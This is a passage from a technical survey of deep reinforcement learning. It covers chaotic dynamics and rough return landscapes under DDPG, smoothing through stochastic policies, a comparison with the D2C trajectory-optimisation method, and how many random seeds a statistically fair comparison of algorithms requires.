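The theorem also concerns trajectories that never end. If an episode has a fixed number of steps and the dynamics are differentiable, the return does have a gradient, though it may be very steep. With λ = 0.16 and γ = 0.99, a small difference can grow by a factor of about three million in 100 steps, even after discounting. A gradient that is accurate only over a tiny distance is of little use to an algorithm whose updates are much larger. On Hopper and the walker, a fall also ends the episode, which can make the return discontinuous, a case the theorem does not cover.

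### Lyapunov exponents of trained policies

Researchers can measure whether simulated bodies exceed the threshold. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained TD3, SAC and Dreamer V3 (which learns a model of its environment) with three seeds each on seven tasks. They disturbed the state by 0.0001 and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed trajectories for 1,000 steps.

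For TD3 and SAC, λ was negative when the task was to move a point or balance a pole, and positive on the walker and the cheetah. A body that received no torques had λ = 0, so the sensitivity came from the policies' control of the bodies. For Dreamer V3, λ ranged from 0.015 for swinging up a pole to 0.169 for the walker's standing task, and all seven values were above the threshold of 0.010 for γ = 0.99. For the walker's walking task, λ was 0.161, which gives a guaranteed exponent of only 0.06.

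In one test on a walker trained with SAC, changing the torso's initial angle by 0.0005 degrees or less made the trajectories diverge after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably.

Young and Pugeault also trained a version of Dreamer V3 with a penalty on diverging predictions. The penalty lowered λ on six of the seven tasks but brought it below the threshold on only one.

These measurements help explain how quickly two training runs can diverge. At λ = 0.16, an error of one part in ten million, about the size of a rounding error in a 32-bit network, grows to full size in about 100 steps. In Nagarajan and colleagues' Breakout experiment, rounding errors took tens of thousands of steps to matter, probably because a tiny change in DQN's estimates rarely changes which action it chooses. DDPG sends every small difference in the actor's output directly to the joints. Once a DDPG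 walker can walk, rounding alone could therefore give two otherwise identical runs different data within one episode.

### Looking for roughness in the landscape

Wang and colleagues also plotted return landscapes. They drew random weights for a small network and estimated a policy gradient at those weights using a randomised policy. They then switched off the randomness and computed the cost at many closely spaced points along the gradient direction.

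On a single pendulum, which is not chaotic, the plot was close to a straight line. On the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, it became rougher as γ increased and was completely jagged at 0.99. Hopper's plot was nearly straight at γ = 0.8, uneven at 0.9 and jagged at 0.99. The theorem predicts this increase in roughness, because a higher γ lowers both the threshold and the exponent.

A plot shows only one direction, and an actor has thousands. The paper therefore proposes a sampling test:

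1. Draw many sets of weights from a normal distribution centred on θ, with standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the cost of each and the variance of these costs.
3. Repeat with other values of σ, and plot the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of σ.

If the landscape's steepness is bounded, halving σ at least halves the typical difference in cost and so divides the variance by at least four, which gives the plotted line a slope of 2 or more. A slope below 2 indicates roughness, and half the slope estimates the Hölder exponent. With γ = 0.9, the slope was 1.98 on the pendulum. On the acrobot the estimated exponent was 0.43, and on Hopper the slope was far below 2.

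The test cannot distinguish a landscape without a gradient from one that is smooth only at scales smaller than the smallest σ. Each cost was a sum over 1,000 steps, so if the simulated dynamics were differentiable, all of these landscapes were smooth at some scale. Roughness at the scale of an update matters more for training than whether a gradient exists.

The policies in these experiments were also random rather than trained. For Hopper, the weights had a standard deviation of 10, so a network with 64 hidden units would often output values dozens of times larger than the torque limits. Such a controller switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other. Its landscape may therefore be much rougher than the landscape around a new DDPG actor, whose torques start near zero. Rahn and colleagues' measurements are better evidence about trained policies for this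 reason.

### Why DDPG still has a gradient to follow

The proof by Silver and colleagues that the deterministic policy gradient exists does not contradict this, because it assumes, among other conditions, that the next state has a probability density that changes smoothly with the action. Cai, Pan and Tang (2018) point out in *Deterministic Policy Gradients With General State Transitions* that the proof does not work without this condition. A simulator without noise never meets it, because each action leads to exactly one next state. The theorem behind DDPG therefore does not cover most of the simulated bodies on which researchers test DDPG.

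Cai and colleagues construct a task in which the gradient of the value with respect to the state exists only if γ is below 1/4. In that task, the gap between two states can grow fourfold per step, so λ = log 4, and the condition λ < −log γ gives the same limit. They also prove that the policy gradient exists whenever γ is below 1/(nc), where n is the number of values in the state and c is the most that one unit of change in any of them can change any value in the next state. For a walker with 17 state values, this bound is below 0.06 even if c is only 1. Meeting the bound is sufficient but not necessary, so the policy gradient may or may not exist at γ = 0.99.

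Cai, Pan and Tang (2019), in *Deterministic Value-Policy Gradients*, show that when a policy settles into a repeating loop of states, the gradient exists if one trip around the loop, with discounting included, shrinks small gaps between states enough. A regular gait might come close to such a loop, but a chaotic trajectory does not repeat, so the condition does not cover it.

DDPG still has a gradient to follow when the true return has none, because its actor uses the critic's estimate of the return. The critic is a neural network, which has a finite slope at almost every action. When the true return has no gradient, this slope reflects how the network has smoothed over its data. Two critics may smooth the same rough values differently, so a chaotic task may increase the differences between runs. Nobody has measured how large this effect is in DDPG.

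The critic's estimates may also lag behind the policy. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, argue that on chaotic tasks a small policy update can change the true values so much that the value network needs many more updates than the policy. When they gave a basic policy gradient method more value updates per iteration, it matched or beat PPO on standard tasks with simulated bodies. Their method trains a stochastic policy on fresh data, so the result does not transfer directly to DDPG, but it is consistent with TD3's practice of updating the critic more often than the actor.

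### How random actions smooth the landscape

PPO typically draws each action from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that this randomness changes the function that training climbs. For a given state, it becomes the average of the Q-values around μ:

L(μ, σ) = average of Q(s, μ + σz), where z is a standard normal random number

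Mathematicians call this kind of smoothing *mollification*. The formula also describes how heat spreads along a rod, with μ as the position and σ² as the time. An uneven initial temperature becomes smooth immediately and gets smoother as time passes. L is likewise smooth for any σ above zero, even if Q has no gradient anywhere.

Averaging flattens short ripples more than long ones, reducing a ripple of wavelength w to a fraction e^(−2π²σ²/w²) of its original height. With σ = 0.1, a ripple of wavelength 0.1 practically vanishes, while one of wavelength 1.0 keeps 82 per cent of its height. With σ = 0.01, the ripple of wavelength 0.1 also keeps 82 per cent. A policy gradient method with enough randomness can therefore climb the broad shape of a landscape that is jagged in detail.

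The analysis assumes exact Q-values and mainly considers one state at a time. The full update averages over states, and improvements in different directions can cancel, so smoothing does not guarantee a good final policy.

### The price of smoothing

Smoothing also changes the problem, because the policy with the best average return over noisy actions may not be the best policy without the noise. Averaging may also entirely remove a high but narrow peak in the return.

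Wang and colleagues trained Hopper to stand still at four noise levels, with five seeds each. Training went well with σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.005, the landscape remained too rough and the hopper did not learn to stand. Training also failed with σ = 5. Hopper's torques range from −1 to 1, so noise that large pushes about five in six torques to a limit when the mean is zero, which leaves the policy little control.

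The landscape was jagged around the initial policy but smooth around the final policy after successful training with σ = 0.05. Training can therefore remove the initial roughness by finding a policy that makes the body's motion stable. Standing still is a favourable case, however, because nearby trajectories converge to a stable stance.

Their example of too much smoothing is a flat model of a quadrotor with two propellers that has to hover level. Even a slight difference in thrust tips it over. The dynamics are not chaotic, but the best policy sits on a narrow spike in the landscape. The researchers started training at that policy, with σ = 0.1. The return dropped after one round of updates and never recovered.

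They attribute the drop to smoothing, which removed the spike. The experiment does not fully establish this, because they also rescaled every gradient to a fixed length, so the policy had to take a step of the same size even from the top of the spike. That step alone could have caused the drop.

In the heat analogy, gradually reducing the noise means running time backwards, which makes the recovered detail extremely sensitive to small errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that on a chaotic task, two runs with almost the same noisy policy could end at very different deterministic ones. Silver and colleagues proved that the gradient for a random policy approaches the deterministic gradient as its noise goes to zero, but under conditions that exclude this case. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) analyses training with noise and then removing it,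 but part of its analysis also assumes that the deterministic policy's return is smooth in the weights.

### What a deterministic actor forgoes

DDPG's exploration noise gives the critic more varied data but does not smooth the function the critic is trained to fit, because the targets are computed using the actor's noiseless actions from the next step onwards. Any smoothing therefore comes from the critic network, and setting σ does not determine the width of that smoothing.

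TD3 restores part of the averaging by adding noise to the next action in the critic's target. The critic then learns approximately the value of a policy that will act with a little randomness in future, although the actor still follows the slope at one action. In *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018), the critic instead estimates the average Q-value of actions drawn around *a*. These averages satisfy their own Bellman equation, so the program can learn them directly.

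The noise could also come from the simulated body. In *Equivalence of stochastic and deterministic policy gradients* (Todorov, 2025), a deterministic policy chooses a torque and the simulator adds normally distributed noise before applying it. If the cost is quadratic in the torques, the policy gradient is the same as if the policy added the noise itself. The Q-values are smoother when the simulator adds the noise, because they already average over it. A deterministic actor can therefore have a smooth objective if its environment is noisy enough. Todorov did not test this in experiments, and the usual simulated bodies add no such noise.

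It remains unclear how much noise is enough. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) prove that the distribution of returns changes smoothly with the state if nearby states have sufficiently similar distributions of next states. With γ = 0.99, the distance between two states' next-state distributions may be at most about 1 per cent greater than the distance between the states themselves. They regard fully deterministic, fully observed systems as a special case because most practical problems contain some noise, but DDPG's standard tests are close to that case.

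However, noise alone may not meet their condition. The distance they use between two distributions is never smaller than the distance between their averages, and adding the same noise to both next states doesn't change the distance between the averages. The density condition of Silver and colleagues gives a clearer reason to expect a gradient in a noisy environment, but it doesn't limit how steep the gradient can be. With very little noise, the return could still rise and fall many times within the length of a single update.

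## DDPG compared with trajectory optimisation on the same tasks

In *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Parunandi and colleagues (2020) compared DDPG with their own method, decoupled data-based control (D2C), on the same tasks. If D2C gives nearly the same result in every run of a task on which DDPG's results vary, the task alone can't be the cause of the variation. They attribute the variation to DDPG's search over a large neural network that has to work in every state.

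The comparison used six simulated tasks. The first two were to swing up a pendulum and to swing up a pole on a cart. Three involved swimming, with a three-link swimmer, a six-link swimmer, and a fish with 26 state values and six controls. In the last, the controller varied the temperature and an external field across a 20 × 20 grid of material until stripes formed.

### D2C step by step

D2C first looks for a single sequence of actions from a fixed starting state, such as the 30 torques that swing up the pendulum in 30 steps. This sequence is *open-loop*, meaning that each action depends only on the time, not on the state the body has reached. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that open-loop sequences are faster to compute than policies, and that feedback can make them robust afterwards.

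D2C finds the action sequence with the *iterative linear quadratic regulator* (iLQR). In a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, the next state is a linear function of the state and action, the cost is quadratic, and a formula gives the best actions. Most bodies have nonlinear dynamics, so iLQR solves an approximate LQR problem around the current trajectory, moves to the new trajectory, and repeats.

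1. Set all the actions to zero and simulate an episode.
2. At each step of the trajectory, disturb the state and action slightly in random directions, simulate one step from each disturbed state, and fit a linear model to the results.
3. Work backwards from the last step, using these models and the cost function to compute a correction to each action.
4. Simulate an episode with the corrected actions. If the cost does not fall enough, try smaller corrections.
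5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the cost settles.

D2C then adds linear feedback around the planned trajectory:

action at step t = planned action + Kₜ × (actual state − planned state)

The *gain* Kₜ sets how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation from the plan. In an example with invented numbers, the plan for one step is a push of 0.4 with the pole leaning by 0.10, and the gain for the lean is 5. If the pole actually leans by 0.12, the controller pushes with 0.4 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.5.

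Linear feedback is reliable only near the planned trajectory. After a large disturbance, D2C can replan from the current state. With strong noise, each new plan took about 25 seconds for the fish and 90 seconds for the six-link swimmer, which was too slow for real-time control on the computer used.

### The number of unknowns

The open-loop search has one unknown for each control at each time step. Wang and colleagues compared the total number of unknowns with the number of weights in DDPG's networks.

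| Task | Unknowns in D2C's search | Weights in DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 30 | 244,002 |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 245,602 |
| Three-link swimmer | 3,200 | 251,103 |
| Six-link swimmer | 7,500 | 258,006 |
| Fish | 7,200 | 266,806 |
| Material | 80,000 | 601,001 |

(The figure for the material assumes 800 controls. The paper's text describes 200, which would give 20,000 unknowns.)

The DDPG figures include the critic, which has 122,201 weights on the pendulum, compared with 121,801 for the actor. The D2C figures leave out the feedback gains. The fish needs 6 × 26 gains at each of 1,200 steps, or 187,200 in all, which is more than the number of weights in its DDPG actor. D2C's finished controller is therefore not always small. But D2C computes the gains by formula once it has the trajectory, so it searches for only 7,200 numbers.

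Wang and colleagues say that smaller networks stopped DDPG from converging. Goyal, Chakravorty and colleagues argue in a companion paper, *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning in Nonlinear Continuous State Space Problems* (2020), that the variance of a learned solution grows faster than exponentially with the order of the approximation. They conclude that only local feedback can be learned accurately. It is unclear what this implies for DDPG, because a neural network has no obvious order in this sense.

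### How much the runs differed

Wang and colleagues trained D2C 16 times on each task they tested for repeatability, changing only the seed. The runs were almost identical on the cart and pole, and the spread was small even on the six-link swimmer and the fish.

The paper also plots the distance to the target at the end of a noise-free episode for four instances of each method, trained with identical settings. The D2C results nearly coincide, while the DDPG results are scattered. The table gives the training times and what the paper calls the training variance.

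| Task | Time, D2C | Time, DDPG | Variance, D2C | Variance, DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.3 seconds | 38 minutes | 0.00007 | 0.08 |
| Cart and pole | 1.6 seconds | 1.8 hours | 0.0004 | 0.16 |
| Three-link swimmer | 3.1 minutes | 10.8 hours | 0.0007 | 0.05 |
| Six-link swimmer | 2.1 minutes | 24.5 hours | 0.0023 | not measured |
| Fish | 0.9 minutes | 34.5 hours | 0.0016 | not measured |

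The comparison of variances covers only three tasks, because DDPG took too long to train repeatedly on the other two. On those three, DDPG's standard deviation was about 35, 20 and 8 times as large as D2C's. A standard deviation estimated from four runs is uncertain by about 40 per cent, far too little to explain these differences.

D2C trained faster than DDPG on the swimmers, even though it needed more simulated episodes, because it used less computation per episode. On the fish, DDPG did not find a successful policy in the time allowed, and on the material it did not reach the desired pattern.

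Wang and colleagues suspect that DDPG's runs may only seem to converge. Their program reduced the exploration noise scale from 0.35 to 0.05 during training. With less noise, even an unchanged actor would usually score better in its training episodes, so the learning curve could rise and level off even if the actor had not reached an optimum. Saving actors throughout training and scoring them without noise would test this. The shrinking noise cannot directly explain the scatter in final distances, because those distances were measured without noise, but it could contribute indirectly. A run that explores little collects little data that would move its actor away from a poor policy.

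### Why the comparison does not isolate the neural network

D2C and DDPG differ in what the seed affects, as well as in the number of unknowns. D2C always starts from an action sequence of all zeros, and its seed affects only the small disturbances used to fit the linear models. DDPG's seed changes the initial weights, the exploration and the training batches. A harder test of D2C would start each run from a different random action sequence.

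D2C also has more information than DDPG, because it uses the formula for the cost, whereas DDPG receives only the reward for each step. To fit its models, D2C has to place the simulated body in chosen states along the trajectory, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a real robot. *D2C 2.0* (Parunandi, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) classes the method as local and model-based for this reason, although D2C never builds a model of the whole system.

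The DDPG baseline may also have been weak. It came from the public library keras-rl and used the same settings, apart from the batch size, for all tasks. Since DDPG's scores depend heavily on the implementation and settings, a different implementation or more tuning might have changed the result.

The fixed starting state suits D2C, which needs only one trajectory and feedback control near it. A neural policy could in principle handle many starting states. To test this, Wang and colleagues disturbed both controllers with increasing noise. D2C ended closer to the target than DDPG at every noise level, and replanning improved it further. DDPG's policies were therefore no more robust than D2C, at least around this one starting state. A fixed start is not unusual, since the standard walking tasks also begin from almost the same state every time.

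A greater limitation is that none of the six tasks involves a legged robot. In *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*, Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020) say that their supporting theory needs smooth trajectories and does not hold for legged robots, whose motion changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground. Chaotic tasks would also be difficult, because the linear models would be accurate only very close to the trajectory. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about Hopper, HalfCheetah and the walker, where researchers have most often measured the spread between DDPG runs.

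Wang and colleagues also trained DDPG with random noise added to the motors of the pendulum and the cart-pole. Such noise can smooth the Q-values, but DDPG trained at a given noise level did no better when tested at that level. It learned a good policy only when the noise was small.

The experiment shows that training runs on the simpler tasks do not have to end differently. It does not show that policy network size causes the spread, because the critic, exploration, optimiser and starting point also changed. Training a much smaller policy with DDPG's own updates would test this more directly. Silver and colleagues got consistent results with a tiny policy on the octopus arm, but this is only a partial example of such a test because their critic was also different.

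### Does D2C find the global optimum?

*Decoupled Data Based Approach for Learning to Control Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2019), which introduced D2C, says the method could get stuck in a local minimum of the cost. It suggests that DDPG might avoid this because its training is random. The 2020 papers make the stronger claim that D2C's solution is the global optimum if the dynamics are affine in the control (a term that does not depend on the control plus a term proportional to it), the cost is quadratic in the control, and all the functions are smooth.

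Mohamed and colleagues start from the *Minimum Principle*, a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory must satisfy, much as the slope must be zero at the lowest point of a smooth valley. Solving these conditions backwards from each possible final state gives curves called *characteristics*. They argue that these curves never intersect, so only one trajectory from a given start can satisfy the conditions.

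A simple example contradicts this. A point starts at x = 0.1 on a line and moves for one second at a velocity u that the controller chooses. Moving costs ½u² per second, and the final position costs (x² − 1)², which is zero at two targets, −1 and 1. The dynamics are affine in u, the cost is quadratic in u, and everything is smooth. A constant velocity is the cheapest way to reach any final position, so the total cost is

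J(u) = ½u² + ((0.1 + u)² − 1)²

This function has a minimum of 0.36 at u = 0.78 and another of 0.53 at u = −0.95. Both satisfy the Minimum Principle, but only the first is the global optimum. Gradient descent reaches the global optimum from u = 0 but ends at the worse minimum from u = −0.5.

The error is to assume that characteristics cannot intersect in state space. Each characteristic describes both the state and the slope of the remaining cost with respect to the state. Two characteristics can pass through the same state with different slopes, but they can't share both state and slope, because they would then be the same curve. In the example, three characteristics start at x = 0.1, one for each minimum and one for the peak between them. *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations for Rydberg-blockade processes* (2024), which applies the same mathematics to quantum systems, notes that the method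 gives several values for the optimal cost when characteristics cross in state space.

The argument still fails if the cost is quadratic in the state as well. If we add a second state variable z = x² − 1, which changes at the rate 2xu, the final cost becomes z² and the dynamics are still affine in u, but the two minima remain.

Mohamed and colleagues have some evidence for a single optimum, but only for two one-dimensional systems. On these, repeated open-loop planning gave results close to those of dynamic programming, which searches over all the states. Abhijeet and Chakravorty (2026), in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Perspective on Optimal Control*, show that under mild assumptions iLQR always finds a direction that reduces the cost. They say that it converges to "an optimum", which could be either minimum in the example.

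D2C's small spread therefore shows that its runs reach the same solution, but that solution may not be the best one. Every run starts from zeros, so all of them could settle in the same local minimum.

### A non-convex problem on which all runs agree

Non-convexity in the action can separate two runs, as the critic with two peaks showed, but a non-convex problem can also have just one optimum. In the LQR problem, for example, the policy multiplies the state by a gain, and the cost is generally a non-convex function of that gain. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that policy gradient methods still converge to the global optimum if the starting gain is *stabilising*, meaning that it brings the state back towards zero.

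A small example shows how this is possible. With one state value and one constant gain, the cost is convex, so the example uses a different gain at each of two steps. The state starts at 1. The first action subtracts a fraction k₁ of the state, and the second subtracts a fraction k₂ of what remains. The cost is the sum of the squares of the two actions and the final state:

J = k₁² + (1 − k₁)² × [ k₂² + (1 − k₂)² ]

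The cost J is 1 at both (k₁, k₂) = (0, 0) and (1, 4). If J were convex, it would be at most 1 at their midpoint, (0.5, 2), but it is 1.5 there.

Even so, J has only one point where both slopes are zero. The slope in k₂ is (1 − k₁)² × (4k₂ − 2), which is zero only if k₂ = ½ or k₁ = 1. At k₁ = 1, the slope in k₁ is 2, so no optimum lies there. With k₂ = ½, the slope in k₁ is zero only at k₁ = ⅓, where the cost reaches its global minimum of ⅓. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches this minimum from any starting point, because it is the only place where both slopes are zero.

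The starting point still affects how long convergence takes. If each update subtracts 0.02 times the slope, a run from (0, 0) brings k₂ within 0.01 of its best value in about 100 updates, while a run from (1, 4) needs about 2,500. After 500 updates, the first run has a cost of 0.33 and the second still has a cost of 0.96. Someone who stopped both runs at that point might conclude that they had found different optima, although more training would bring them together.

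*Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends global convergence to problems close to LQR. Neither result guarantees that repeated DDPG runs will end in the same policy, even on an LQR task, because DDPG trains a neural network instead of a gain and uses a gradient estimated from a learned critic instead of the true gradient.

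## How many runs a fair comparison needs

When results vary as much between runs as DDPG's do, two equally good algorithms will have different averages, and chance can also hide a real difference. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of chance, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how many are needed.

### Deriving the number

Suppose a researcher trains two algorithms n times each. The scores of both algorithms have a standard deviation of σ between seeds, and their true averages differ by Δ. The average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between the two averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

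A *false positive* is a difference found between equally good algorithms. The observed gap between such algorithms exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction 5 per cent of the time, so a researcher who ignores smaller gaps keeps the false positive rate at 5 per cent. The symbol z₁ denotes the multiplier 1.96.

The *power* of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real difference. If the true difference is Δ, the observed gap varies around Δ, and 80 per cent of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. Call this multiplier z₂. For 80 per cent power, Δ must therefore equal z₁ + z₂ standard errors:

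Δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per algorithm:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / Δ²

With these values, n is about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². On Hopper, where single DDPG runs had a standard deviation of about 1,000 points, detecting a difference of 1,000 points takes about 16 runs of each algorithm, and detecting a difference of 500 takes about 63. With the usual five runs, the smallest difference a researcher could detect with 80 per cent power is about 1,800 points, which is more than DDPG's average score on that task.

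*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, uses the same formula. Verma warns that σ must be the spread between independent runs, not the fluctuation of one run's score during training or the sampling error of a finite test.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because it treats σ as known. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated thousands of comparisons using a t-test, which estimates σ from the runs. The table shows the share in which the test detected the difference when scores were normally distributed.

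| Runs per algorithm | Difference of half a standard deviation | Difference of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 28% |
| 10 | 18% | 56% |
| 20 | 34% | 87% |
| 30 | 48% | 97% |

For the smaller difference, power reached 69 per cent with 50 runs and 94 per cent with 100.

They also trained SAC and TD3 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC's average was 0.93 standard deviations higher than TD3's, and the formula gives about 18 runs for a difference of that size. The paper gives 10 to 15, which is hard to reconcile with its own simulations, where ten runs were enough to detect a slightly larger difference only 56 per cent of the time.

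### Testing DDPG against itself

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same DDPG program on HalfCheetah, as if each set came from a different algorithm. Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031. A 95 per cent interval from resampling the runs put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points. Both results count as significant, so either test would have led to the false conclusion that one algorithm was better.

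The next experiment compared two real variants of DDPG, one with exploration noise on the actor's actions and one with noise on its weights. Five pilot runs of each gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, respectively, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test found no significant difference. Five runs of each had an estimated 51 per cent chance of missing a true gap of this size, compared with 19 per cent for ten runs. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

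Those percentages assume a one-sided test, which detects a difference in only one direction. The formula assumes a two-sided test and gives 12 runs. With that test, the chance of missing a real difference is about two thirds for five runs and 30 per cent for ten.

Five pilot runs are a weak basis for deciding how many runs a comparison needs. Their standard deviation can easily be 40 per cent too low, and in one example from Colas and colleagues, this error leads a researcher to plan seven runs instead of 17. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs. The gap measured in a pilot is also uncertain, so it is safer to set Δ to the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

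One study measured false positives by running DDPG 42 times, repeatedly drawing two groups from these runs and testing for a difference. With five runs per group, the resampling test found a difference in about 10 per cent of draws, twice the intended 5 per cent, because five runs are too few to represent the full range of outcomes well. The rate for Welch's test was slightly above 5 per cent, possibly because the scores seemed to form two clusters.

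Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) did a similar test with larger groups in *GEP-PG*, a paper on exploration. They ran DDPG 40 times on HalfCheetah and 40 times on Continuous Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. From each set of 40 runs, they drew two groups of 20 and compared the last policies and the best policy of each run, repeating this 1,000 times.

| Task and policies compared | Significant by t-test | Significant by resampling |
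|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, last policies | 0% | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, best policy | 0% | 0% |
| Mountain Car, last policies | 0% | 5.1% |
| Mountain Car, best policy | 0% | 0% |

One study concluded that 20 runs are enough to counter the variance. Five runs were too few for TRPO, where Henderson and colleagues found that groups of five differed from one another.

However, the zeros are suspicious. A test at the 5 per cent level should find a difference in about 50 of 1,000 random splits, whether the groups contain five runs or 20. If the two groups could share runs, the expected number would be about five, and seven zeros would still be unlikely. Something in the procedure probably made the tests too strict, so the table is poor evidence that 20 runs are enough. The contrast with the groups of five is also weak, because that result came from a different algorithm, a single split and a test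 on whole learning curves.

Larger groups of runs reduce the accidental gaps between average scores. DDPG's final scores on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 1,102 in this study. If two groups run the same program, the gap between their averages has a standard deviation of about 700 points with five runs per group and 350 with 20.

Reducing σ has the same effect as adding runs. The method in *GEP-PG* fills the replay buffer with varied behaviour from a separate search before DDPG starts training. For DDPG with noise on the weights, this raised the HalfCheetah average from 4,961 to 5,740 and cut the standard deviation from 1,288 to 573. If two algorithms both had the smaller standard deviation, detecting a given difference between them would take a fifth as many runs.

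Testing on several tasks further increases the number of runs needed. With eight tasks and a 5 per cent false positive rate on each, the chance of at least one false positive is 34 per cent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5 per cent by the number of tasks. This keeps that chance at 5 per cent or less, but detecting a difference of one standard deviation then takes 26 runs instead of 16.

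### When some runs fail outright

All these calculations concern averages, but sometimes few runs score near the average. On Mountain Car, DDPG with action noise reached the goal within 50,000 steps in only 22 per cent of 1,000 trials. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, minus a penalty for acceleration, while a car that never reaches it learns to stand still and scores about zero. The average therefore mostly reflects how many runs reached the goal, much as the failed walker runs lowered DrQ-v2's average.

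In an invented example, algorithms A and B each have ten training runs. Eight runs of A score 950 and two fail, scoring 100, while every run of B scores 800.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 780 | 800 |
| Interquartile mean | 950 | 800 |
| Runs above 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Runs above 900 | 80% | 0% |
| Average shortfall from a target of 900 | 160 | 100 |

B has a slightly higher mean, although a run of A beats a run of B four times out of five. The *interquartile mean* discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends it because a few extreme scores cannot dominate it, and it uses more of the data than the median does. In the example, it discards both of A's failed runs. If a third run failed, A's interquartile mean would drop from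 950 to 808.

Agarwal and colleagues designed the measure for sets of tasks. They rescale the scores on each task to a common range, pool all the runs and discard the lowest and highest quarters. If an algorithm fails in every run on one of six tasks, the calculation could therefore exclude all of those runs. Their *optimality gap*, the average shortfall from a target score, counts such failures but gives no extra credit for scores above the target.

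They also recommend *bootstrap intervals*. To compute one, a program draws a new sample of the same size from the existing runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results forms the interval. On a set of 26 Atari games, resampling within each task and pooling the tasks gave reliable intervals with ten runs per task, but intervals that were too narrow with three. The method has less data on a single task, which is consistent with the false positives for DDPG.

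Bootstrap resampling cannot reveal an outcome that never occurred in the original runs. If a fifth of an algorithm's runs fail, a sample of five runs will include no failures about a third of the time, and the bootstrap interval will then not reflect the risk of failure.

A *performance profile* plots the share of runs that exceed each score. The rows for 500 and 900 in the table are two points on such a curve. The profile shows failures and high scores together, but when it pools several tasks, as the one for SAVO does, readers cannot tell which tasks the failures came from.

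Rank-based tests can make false positives more common, even though they are often suggested for scores that are not normally distributed. In the simulations in *A Hitchhiker's Guide*, the Mann-Whitney test had a false positive rate above 10 per cent at every sample size when both algorithms' scores formed two clusters and one algorithm's scores had twice the spread of the other's. *A Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends Welch's test with a significance threshold below 5 per cent.

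Agarwal and colleagues prefer reporting the size of a difference with a confidence interval to classifying results as significant or non-significant. The formula is still useful for planning, because the same standard error determines the width of the interval. With 16 runs of each algorithm, a 95 per cent interval for the difference extends about 0.7 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

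### Twenty seeds on eight tasks

Faster simulators have made it practical to use larger samples. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a set of tasks that run entirely on a GPU and used it to measure how results stabilize as the number of runs grows. They trained PPO and seven *safe* reinforcement learning methods, which try to earn reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. They ran each method with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. All eight methods learn from fresh data, so the results do not cover DDPG or TD3, and SAC appears only in a side experiment.

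In one study, half the width of the 95 per cent interval was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, averaged over the tasks, the methods, and both reward and cost. With ten seeds, it was about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks and 30 per cent on the hardest. It stayed near 30 per cent on the hardest tasks even with 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn a useful policy.

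Three runs can also give similar results by luck. In Reacher Reach, an arm has to avoid hazards on its way to a target, and in Point Push, a robot pushes a block to a goal. On both tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, so three runs alone would not have shown the wider spread.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that most tasks gain little from more than five seeds, though they use ten for their main results. Their conclusion is about how precisely the runs estimate one average, and it is harder to tell two similar algorithms apart. With five runs of each algorithm, a test detects a difference of one standard deviation only 28 per cent of the time.

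On one GPU, a PPO run of 500 million steps on Reacher Reach took 13 minutes and a SAC run took 41. DDPG, like SAC, uses a replay buffer, so its run time would probably be closer to SAC's. At SAC's speed, 16 runs would take about 11 hours.

*SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, recommends at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. It found that 38 of the papers discussed neither multiple runs nor variance.

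### One policy over many episodes

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) divides the variation in a score into differences between training seeds, between test maps and between evaluation episodes, because more runs address the first, more maps the second and more episodes the third. Ten thousand episodes can measure one policy very precisely but give no information about what the next seed will produce. Nor does training more seeds show how consistently any one trained policy behaves.

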